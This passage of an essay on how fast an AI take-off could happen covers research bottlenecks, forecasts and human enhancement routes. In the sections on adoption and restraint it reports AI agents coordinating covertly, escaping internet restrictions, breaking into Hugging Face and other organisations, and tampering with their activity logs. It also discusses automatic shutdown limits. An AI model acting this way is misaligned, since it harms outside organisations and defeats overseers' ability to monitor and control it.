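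The economics blog Noahpinion summarises his reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* He thought that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability would bring a smaller gain in speed, and that progress would require exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign that progress had accelerated, but METR's report has since weakened this last point, at least for Anthropic.

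Naam's later evidence, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is data from inside OpenAI and Google on what agents achieve in ordinary work. He argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks because they must be marked automatically, while real research is messy. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart had predicted.

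Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, and METR studied only Anthropic. Both could be right. Models might improve twice as fast on tasks with clear answers but much more slowly on the rest. The speed of research would then depend on how much of it consists of tasks without clear answers, and choosing which experiments to run is among the least clear-cut of these.

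The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is more like the neat kind. According to Noahpinion, he compares it with mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours in 2026. He expects AI research to advance the same way, through great persistence applied to many easy gains. Later results support the mathematics half of his comparison. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* in late November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of machine-checkable code to 76,000.

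The second half is more doubtful. A computer can check a formal proof with far less work than finding it takes. Testing a new way of training large models means training models with it, and a method that works on small ones may fail on large ones. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has been costing more even as progress has sped up. They concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

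### Forecasts since November 2026

METR's report moved several forecasters towards earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, said the explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR said some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year, and asked for far more and better evidence. Mother Jones adds that even most people who worry about such risks think the extreme ones are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

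Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. In 2018 he made the best-known case for a slow take-off. Events have partly followed his argument, since companies have built and sold a long series of gradually improving systems. But the world economy is nowhere near doubling in four years at recent growth rates, so a take-off that finished in 2027 would count as fast by his test.

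The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, thinks a system able to fully automate AI research is more likely than not to arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance a little below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, unless someone deliberately slows the work. He also warns that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can greatly change the date.

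The model with fixed hardware shows how large that effect can be. Suppose AI took over all the research while software efficiency was doubling every ten weeks. If r were 2, software would improve about 500-fold in just over seven months, and each doubling would then take less than 100 hours. If r were 0.7, the second doubling would take more than three months and the third more than four. Both values are compatible with what the companies have published.

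Forecasters also disagree about whether events are ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it. Mowshowitz puts them several months ahead based on the speed-up in research, while Naam puts them behind based on the length of real tasks that agents can finish. The two measures rise together in the scenario, but in 2026 they seem to have diverged.

### A take-off without precursors?

Vinge said in 2005 that a hard take-off would arrive without obvious precursors. One that began in the next few years would have obvious precursors in the ordinary sense, since companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and newspapers report them. The researchers also couldn't say, as Vinge imagined in 1993, that all their earlier models had been "catatonic". The symptoms he listed in the same essay have proved more accurate, since they included the automation of higher and higher-level jobs.

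The build-up doesn't show when a runaway would start. After eleven weeks with the internal data, METR's staff still could not tell whether research was going 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, and people outside the company knew even less. The staff saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

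Under Amdahl's law, research could also speed up suddenly after AI's share of the work had risen gradually. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast when AI's share was 50%, ten times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. A take-off within 100 hours would require research to go roughly 100 times as fast as it did in 2025. The share could rise by the same few points every month, and most of the acceleration would still come as the last human tasks disappeared. The speed of research would quadruple in the month when the share went from 96% to 99%, but someone who tracked only the share would see nothing unusual.

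## What could slow a take-off down?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is about machines designing machines, but design is only part of what AI research needs. Researchers also need chips to test ideas on, electricity to run the chips, and sometimes evidence from the physical world. A shortage of any of these, or a decision to stop, could slow a take-off.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, shows how much a single bottleneck matters. If nothing can speed up a share b of a job, and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole job goes

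1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

times as fast. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and that nothing can shorten ten of them. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that work a thousand times as fast, the project still takes slightly more than ten days. With 10% of the work fixed, the whole project can go at most ten times as fast.

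A tenfold limit on the speed-up would rule out a take-off within 100 hours, which needs roughly a hundredfold speed-up. But at ten times the pace of early 2025, software efficiency would still double every 18 days and improve a thousandfold in six months, if research didn't get harder.

The fixed share may also shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by letting better technology reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. If that share fell by 0.5% for every 1% improvement in technology, a fourfold improvement would cut it from 10% to 5%. Under Amdahl's law, the limit on the speed-up would then rise from ten times to twenty.

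### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so a company that gained millions of automated researchers but no chips might mostly end up with more ideas waiting to be tested. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers once its models were good enough. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the approximately 500,000 tokens that a model used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. If a company with 2,000 human researchers shared its existing experiment chips among 20 million automated researchers instead, each would have a ten-thousandth of the computing power that a human researcher has now.

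How much a shortage of computing power would slow a take-off depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can always make up for the shortage, but if it is below 1, extra researchers eventually stop helping.

The table shows how much research effort would rise if a company added researchers but no chips. The figures come from a standard economic formula, on the assumption that researchers and computing power start with equal weight.

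| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.893 | 2.9 times | 7.3 times | About 325 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data covered headcount, wages, chip rental prices and the computing power used for training. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, that would suggest computing power and researchers can replace each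 other fairly easily.

Whitfill and Wu analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. The elasticity was 2.58 when they used the total computing power available for research, but −0.10 when they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Although chips had become cheaper, large experiments had become more expensive because the largest models had grown so much, and companies kept paying for the experiments.

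If the elasticity is close to zero, software alone is very unlikely to cause an explosion. In their model, it could do so only if good ideas became easier to find as software improved, so that even a fixed number of human researchers could set one off.

Both estimates depend on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, which makes it hard to learn what would happen if it did. Their headcounts also include people who do no research, and some of their wage figures come from job advertisements.

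The total-computing version uses better data, but one result favours the other version. If the total-computing version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should have left its estimate unchanged, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. It also fell to 0.893 in a check that priced computing power differently. A value below 1 implies a ceiling, but the table shows that the ceiling could be high enough to allow an enormous acceleration first.

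Researchers might get round the problem by learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues, who include Forethought's Tom Davidson, point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones. AI might do this more accurately, design experiments that use less computing power, or find improvements that need no experiments. However, small experiments can mislead. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains when training uses a lot of computing power than when it uses little.

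Whitfill and Wu's model shows how much better extrapolation would have to become. They write the number of useful experiments as

E = x × (research computing power / training computing power)

where x measures how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn from it. If a model a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. This allows a thousand times as many experiments, but only as a one-off gain. To keep the shortage from returning, AI would have to learn from smaller and smaller experiments as it improved. More efficient software is no help by itself, because it improves the experiments and the full-sized models in the same proportion.

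Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiments out of its model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a much larger share for experiments than Whitfill and Wu assumed. If the ratio they assumed was wrong by the same factor every year, their estimates would not change, but both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio shifted over time.

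Training takes time as well as chips. A large training run can last three months or more, so a company that needed one for each new generation of model could produce only about four generations a year. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but nobody has good evidence on how much a model can improve this way.

### Chips and power stations

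More chips would relieve the shortage of experiments, but they usually take years to arrive. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, while better hardware has to wait for factories, data centres and power supplies.

The number of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow by 1.4% during a 100-hour take-off and about 2.4-fold during the nine months that *AI 2027* allows. Building more chips couldn't revive a very short take-off that had stalled for lack of computing power, but it might help one that lasted a year or two.

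AI could also improve through a slower feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens inside individual companies, and that it could in principle sustain an acceleration without better algorithms. But each round depends on customers, investors and builders, and a shortage of power or capital could interrupt the loop.

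AI might shorten the wait for new hardware. It already helps engineers design chips, and robots might one day do much of the work of making them, although somebody would have to build the robots first. A take-off might also need no new hardware. Forethought thinks software can probably still improve a lot on existing chips. If so, AI could become superintelligent before anyone finishes another data centre.

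### More's two objections

Max More raised several of these problems in 1998, in the discussion of Vinge's ideas that Hanson organised. He questioned Vinge's assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically once AI reached human level, and that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he saw no reason for it to improve itself quickly. People already had human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and had not managed to raise it. A machine that only thought faster would still have a limited imagination and have to wait for the results of its experiments. A community of researchers could match its speed by dividing up the work. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

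In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection in the discussion. He replied that a machine with every human ability would be well above human level, because it would also have a computer's speed and precision. He imagined combining Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat him. The combination could consider how to get its queen to a certain square and check a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI might also perceive program code as directly as people perceive shapes, which would make it much better than its creators at improving its own code.

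Yudkowsky then offered a stronger argument for More's position than More had. He noted that people all have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mean that every kind of mind gets stuck at that level. He answered that people don't wire their own brains. Genes direct that process, so the human plateau may show only where that process stops working well. A mind that could redesign itself might not get stuck at the same point. He still conceded more than once that More could be right.

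He thought the outcome might depend on how much computing power the first such AI needed. If its program was so crude that it used 100 times the computing power of a brain, then matching the brain's efficiency would free 99% of its hardware for further improvement. But if clever programmers had made it run on a tenth of a brain's computing power, it might have no spare hardware and no easy improvements left. It could then stay at human level for years, though he thought ten was the upper limit. If Forethought is right about how much more efficient training could become, today's models are closer to the crude case.

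More's second objection was that even a sudden leap in intelligence would change the world gradually. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would often have to work at their pace, and businesses are slow to reorganise. He thought that one superintelligence, or a few, would not speed up the economy much.

He allowed for an exception if advanced robots and nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, arrived before the superintelligence did. Yudkowsky said little about this objection, but he expected the AI to keep improving until it could create such technology itself. So their disagreement about the pace of physical change was largely about whether a superintelligence could quickly build its own tools. In the same discussion, the novelist Gregory Benford argued, much like More, that any group that pulled ahead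 of humanity would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge answered that such a group would probably soon have its own infrastructure.

More's point about numbers is weaker now than it was in 1998. He accepted that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, though he didn't expect a radical break. If Chan and colleagues are right about how many AI researchers one company could run, the first human-level AI would soon be one of many.

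### What thinking can't find out

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly develops More's point about experiments. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Biologists can't speed up a cell's metabolism, so their experiments take days, months or years.

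Kelly argues that simulations would help less than people might hope. A simulation can run faster than the real process only by leaving something out, and somebody then has to check whether the missing detail mattered, which takes as long as the real process.

His claim about physicists is too strong. In 1982, researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Better minds might find much more in the evidence people already have. Simulations can also leave out most details and still be accurate. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses centuries ahead without tracking every rock in the solar system.

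Kelly's argument is stronger for processes that are slow and poorly understood. If a drug takes five years to show its effect, a company could test a thousand versions at once, but every trial would still take five years. Kelly accepts that AI would make science much faster, partly by picking the most promising experiments. He denies only that discoveries would come instantly.

He also applies the argument to intelligence itself, since inventing better minds takes trial and error. But in AI research, the trials mostly happen on computers. An AI agent can change a program and see the result without waiting for a cell to divide, so the main limits are computing power and training time.

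The same difference affects what AI can learn. Models now improve at mathematics and coding by attempting problems and checking which attempts work. In biology, the feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. Chan and colleagues also cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI could therefore improve more slowly in subjects without quick, automatic checks. A fast take-off in software might produce a mind that is far better than any person at mathematics and programming but knows little more about ageing than biologists do.

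### Putting AI to use

A mind that was superhuman in every field might still change the physical world slowly at first. New technologies need factories, specialised materials and often a regulator's approval. Companies may also keep people in jobs that AI could do, because new ways of working spread slowly or because the law requires a person.

Slow adoption would do little to stop software from improving, since an AI company can use a new model in its own research without persuading a hospital or a bank to buy it. If outside customers hesitate, the company will have less money for chips, but in a short take-off there would be no time to install new ones anyway.

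Some dangers also spread without a customer adopting the technology or a regulator approving it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents. They were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Biology has a similar imbalance. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. The delays More described would therefore slow the vaccine more than the virus. Attack and defence may be more evenly matched in computer security, because software can carry out both, although the defenders' organisations may still be slow to act.

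### Deliberate restraint

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, halted outside tests of the models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

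OpenAI reported another incident on 20 September, in which an agent got round a restriction on internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. Both companies paused in response to particular failures, and neither promised to keep its overall pace below a fixed limit. OpenAI later released another model in the same series, GPT-6.2 Astra.

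On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for broader restraint in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving, but they don't slow it down. Less than eight weeks after the essay, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

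A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead to a competitor. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore suggest that governments prepare ways to check whether everyone is keeping to an agreement to slow down. Governments could also limit how much AI's capabilities may rise within a given period, or make further development conditional on safety measures. Data centres could have procedures for stopping particular research jobs. However, a government could misuse these powers to slow every company except a favourite. Delay would also postpone benefits such as new medical treatments.

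All of these measures require somebody to notice in time what is happening. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That nine-day delay is more than twice as long as the entire take-off Vinge describes.

A slower take-off would give people more time to act. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all the research and met no bottlenecks, progress would take about a year and a half to reach ten times its current pace. Even then, they expect events to move faster than ordinary lawmaking, so they want governments to write the rules beforehand and put them into force as evidence appears.

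If the take-off lasted only hours, rules that required a human decision would probably take effect too late. An automatic limit might still work, such as a program that shut down a training run when test scores rose too quickly. But it would have to measure the AI's abilities correctly, and the AI would have to be unable to interfere with it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

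## Could enhanced humans keep pace?

A hard take-off skips the transhuman stage only if machines improve faster than people can improve themselves. Vinge argued that intelligence amplification is the easier route because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. In his view, it should be easier to build on that mind than to understand it and then make a machine that has all of it. As a possible precedent, he cited a chemist's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals. But life no longer needs the crystals, which makes the precedent less reassuring than it sounds.

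Jaan Tallinn's objection to merging with machines was about time rather than difficulty. As David Wood summarises it in *Future Technology*, merging presupposes a soft take-off, in which AI improves slowly enough for people to stay in charge. Wood could see why merging appealed to people, given that they already live with pacemakers and cochlear implants. But Tallinn thought a hard take-off required only that computers become better than people at writing software, whether or not Kurzweil's curves continued.

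Vinge and Tallinn could both be right, because a technically easier route can still take longer if it requires surgery, clinical trials or waiting for a child to grow up. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay, draws the opposite lesson from rapid AI progress and calls augmenting the brain "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up". It also quotes Sam Altman's view that people must work out what a successful "merge" looks like or become an evolutionary side branch. These are reasons to want the technology, but the essay concedes that nobody knows whether it would be enough.

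### Choosing embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, and some companies now score them for predicted intelligence. The expected gain from implanting the highest scorer instead of a random embryo is

gain = m × r × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of IQ among children of the same parents, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ among siblings. The value of m depends on the number of embryos and is about 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

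Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), before any useful test existed. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports their result for the best of ten embryos as an average gain of 11.5 IQ points. The formula gives the same answer if the test ranks the embryos perfectly and σ is 7.5, the cautious figure Shulman and Bostrom used.

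Real tests are much less accurate. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American company, announced a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the 14 points are the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is about 7 points, or about 5 with five embryos.

The company's arithmetic is consistent, but people dispute the accuracy of its score. The company says the score explains 19% of the variation in ability between siblings, which makes r about 0.44. With a σ of 10.6, a common assumption for siblings, the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five.

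| Estimate | Average gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, with perfect ranking | 11.5 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | About 7 points |
| Upper bound in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* | 6 points |
| Study in the journal *Cell*, 2019 | About 3 points |

The third estimate, from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, is meant as an upper limit for any score of this kind, and Nucleus claims more. Part of the difference may come from Nucleus's adjustment for the unreliability of the IQ test. The company also checked its score only on siblings of European ancestry, using a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. In September an advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick out the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive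 Medicine had already advised doctors not to use such screening yet.

*How to Make Superbabies* credits Heliospect, another company, with a similar gain of 3 to 7 points. Few parents would get the upper end of these ranges. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) says that many couples have only two or three viable embryos per cycle. Even if Nucleus is right about its accuracy, those couples could expect 3 or 4 points. Exame adds that Britain bans selection for cognitive traits, and that only 2.8% of American babies were conceived by IVF in 2024.

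A rough calculation shows what this could do for research. With a mean IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 740 scores above 145. A gain of 7 points would make such scores about four times as common among the children who received it. But if those children were 2.8% of births, the country would produce only about 9% more people above 145 each year. Even that assumes every IVF family selects for intelligence. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, a woman said that she had paid Nucleus about $10,000 and that her aim was a healthy baby.

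This fits the abstract of *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, where Shulman and Bostrom predict effects over 50 years that are "significant (but likely not drastic)", with larger effects if families select embryos for several generations.

Their more radical proposal was to fit those generations into a few years. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for the stem cells to mature in each round, so ten rounds might take about five years. *Iterated embryo selection* says the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations (one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points). The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. The children would also be less closely related to the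 people raising them, and scientists would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

Neither method shortens childhood, and a child takes at least two decades to become a researcher. Even perfect iterated selection would therefore need about 25 years from the first embryo, plus the time needed to develop the technique. Vinge's 100-hour take-off would end before an IVF embryo was old enough for testing, which clinics usually do at five or six days.

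Genetics also allows a slow version of I. J. Good's argument. A commenter on *SRG 4*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, applied the argument to people instead of machines, so that an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, who could do the same. But each round would take a generation, so four or five would take a century.

Drugs and better nutrition could help people who are already adults, which would avoid the wait. But according to the same guide, Bostrom expected only modest gains from nutrition and thought cognitive drugs were probably not very promising. For comparison, average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century.

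### Connecting brains to computers

A brain–computer interface could enhance an adult researcher without waiting for a child to grow up. Vinge thought a link carrying even 100 bits a second would be of great use to people disabled by strokes, and that engineers might not have to choose its target neurons very precisely, because people can learn to use a crude connection. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but would need a huge web of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast link without giving up an existing sense would be much harder. He suggested experiments in which animals' brains grew around the electrodes from the embryo onwards, but a person enhanced that way would have to grow up before doing any research.

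Progress since then has mostly restored abilities that people had lost. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had used an implant to produce 62 words a minute by attempting to say them. About a quarter of the words were wrong when she could use a large vocabulary. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first trial participant had controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, less than a tenth of Vinge's modest target. By September 2025, according to the company, 12 people had its implant, all of them with severe paralysis. A healthy person with a keyboard would have gained little from the device.

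The limit may lie in the brain rather than the implant. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a paper first published in December 2024, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second. They counted how many possibilities a person chooses between in a given time. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of ordinary English carries only about one bit because the reader can partly guess it from the preceding text. Players of fast video games and competitors in memory contests reach rates within about a factor of two of this figure. The senses take in around a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of it.

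If they are right, a faster connection to a computer wouldn't help a person decide faster. In a take-off of 100 hours, someone who typed 120 words a minute without sleeping would write 720,000 words. One copy of GPT-6 Astra, at its measured speed, would write 20 times as many. The person could direct the machine by choosing among its proposals, but could examine very few of them.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the brain works at much more than 10 bits a second, because the estimate leaves out the rapid, mostly unconscious control of the body. This is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of the whole brain, but it does less to support the case for interfaces, since someone deciding which experiment to run can't easily use the circuits that control balance. A better objection is that Zheng and Meister measured what people express in their behaviour. An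 implant that supplied perfect memory or instant arithmetic might improve each decision without helping people make decisions faster.

Bostrom also doubted that brain implants would let humans keep pace. As *SRG 4* summarises his argument, implants carry serious health risks, the eyes and hands are already hard to compete with, and other parts of the brain would probably become the bottleneck. He also thought one person couldn't simply download another's knowledge, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

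Wearable devices would avoid the surgery. *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that AI could extract useful meaning from the crude signals that electrodes, perhaps in a pair of earphones, pick up through the scalp. Such a device might let an AI assistant work out what the wearer wanted before they finished typing. That would save the wearer some time, but most of the extra intelligence would be in the assistant.

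### Emulating a whole brain

An emulated person could run at whatever speed the hardware allowed, copy themselves, and try out changes to their own mind. Emulation is the only way of enhancing humans that would share most of a machine's advantages, but it is also the furthest from working.

Scientists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and almost forty years later nobody had simulated everything the worm does. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to simulate the brain with simple model neurons, and correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

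A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample. A wiring diagram is also incomplete. It shows which cells connect, but not fully how strongly they affect each other, how each type of cell responds, or how chemical signals and learning change the whole system. The fly model worked without most of these details because it had to predict only a few simple behaviours, but an emulated scientist would need to keep the scientist's knowledge and ability to learn.

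If somebody did solve these problems, the result might be a hard take-off. Hanson described a slower take-off in *Emulations Go Foom*, a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. In his account, the first successful project finds large savings early on, then many small ones that are harder to get. It starts renting out emulated workers once they cost less than human ones, and customers take months or years to accept them.

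Carl Shulman answered in a post called "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" that the project could have its emulated workers work on emulation itself. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, the project can copy its best people instead of recruiting. It can run the copies fast enough to learn any subject they don't know, and add more whenever it gets more computers. A team of a few thousand people of mixed ability might become millions of copies of its best members.

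Shulman set this out with three quantities. Let s be the researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e

and e rises as s rises. He concluded that a small hardware base might let diminishing returns smother progress, while a large one would cause an explosion.

This is the fixed-hardware model again, with e in place of the software level, and it supports only part of his conclusion. If e grows as a power of s, ten times the hardware makes every doubling take a tenth as long. Each doubling is still shorter than the last only if r is above 1. If a project's first doubling would take 90 days and a government gave it 100 times the computers, that doubling would take less than 22 hours. At r = 3, efficiency would then rise a thousandfold within Vinge's 100 hours.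 If the extra researchers duplicated so much work that 100 times as many were only ten times as productive, the first doubling alone would take nine days.

Shulman thought a government would probably seize such a project and give it a large share of the country's server farms. A company left alone could pay for hardware by secretly selling games, music and books its emulations had made.

Hanson replied that being rich doesn't make anyone better at getting richer, since other wealthy groups can invest in research too. He added that the project wouldn't get its own workers cheaply, because it would give up the rent it could have earned on every emulation it kept for research. Shulman answered that only the first project would know how to make affordable emulations, so each dollar it spent would buy much more research. James Miller, an economist, objected that a rival that was expected to make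 a profit could borrow the money.

Hanson's point about lost rent is sound if there is a competitive market for emulated workers, but weaker if one group has the only ones and can earn more by improving them than by renting them out. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how long that group can keep its technology secret. Yudkowsky joked that a sufficiently slow "foom" was indistinguishable from an investment opportunity. Hanson agreed, and took this as a reason to ask for specific evidence that any given case would be fast.

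If emulated humans started the take-off, the new minds would have a human origin, but most humans would not go through a transhuman stage. A few scanned engineers might pass through one within weeks while everyone else stayed the same. But emulation would have to start a take-off before AI research did, and AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors. Emulated scientists therefore seem more likely to result from an AI take-off than to start one.

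### Working in teams with computers

People can work in teams with computers without surgery, brain scanning or waiting for enhanced children to grow up. In his 1993 essay, Vinge suggested letting human–computer teams play in chess tournaments to encourage research on intelligence amplification, just as computer entries had encouraged research on AI. He also wanted decision-support systems in which people guided the program as well as receiving its advice.

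Chess players took up the idea of combining people with computers. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in 1998, each using a computer, and drew 3–3. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were weaker players than the grandmasters, but they were very good at deciding which program to trust in which position.

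The advantage didn't last, because programs became so strong that a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, nearly every game now ends in a draw. Human help still improved a program's play for perhaps 10 to 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. If AI research followed the same course at ten times the speed, the equivalent period would last a year or two.

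Studies of other kinds of work suggest a similar pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, a person working with an AI system did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was the better one and to worsen them when the AI was. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions. Most of the experiments predated the best current models, which would probably outperform the person more often.

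A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues shows how this can happen. Fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference material. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their scores. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must often have ignored or misused its advice. Training might have helped them, but mainly by teaching them when to defer to it.

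People still contribute to AI research by choosing the goals and helping agents through the longer tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues' results favour teams of people and AI in this situation. Working this way also lets people keep up for a while without becoming cleverer, since their tools improve with each new model.

How long that counts as keeping pace depends partly on the definition. Another commenter on *SRG 4* argued that a team of people and ever better AI has no upper limit on its intelligence, so it might keep AI under control. The reply was that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. *Humanity's Next Leap* imagines everyone as the chief executive of a huge staff of AI workers. A chief executive needn't understand every employee's job, but must be able to tell when the company is going wrong. That gets harder as the staff gets larger and faster, since a person processing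 10 bits a second can't read many of its reports.

### How slow would the take-off need to be?

A one-time enhancement would extend people's lead over AI by a fixed number of doublings in AI's productivity. If it made researchers ten times as productive, AI would need a little over three doublings to cancel the gain. That would keep people ahead for an extra 20 months if each doubling took six months, or an extra two weeks if each took 100 hours. To keep pace for good, people would have to keep improving as fast as the machines, and emulation is the only human route that offers an obvious way to do that.

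The waiting times below are rough, and the last two assume that someone first solves the technical problems.

| Route | Wait before it helps research | Take-off that leaves room for it |
|---|---|---|
| Human–computer teams | None | Months or years, for as long as people add something |
| Implants for healthy adults | Probably many years of development and trials | A decade or more |
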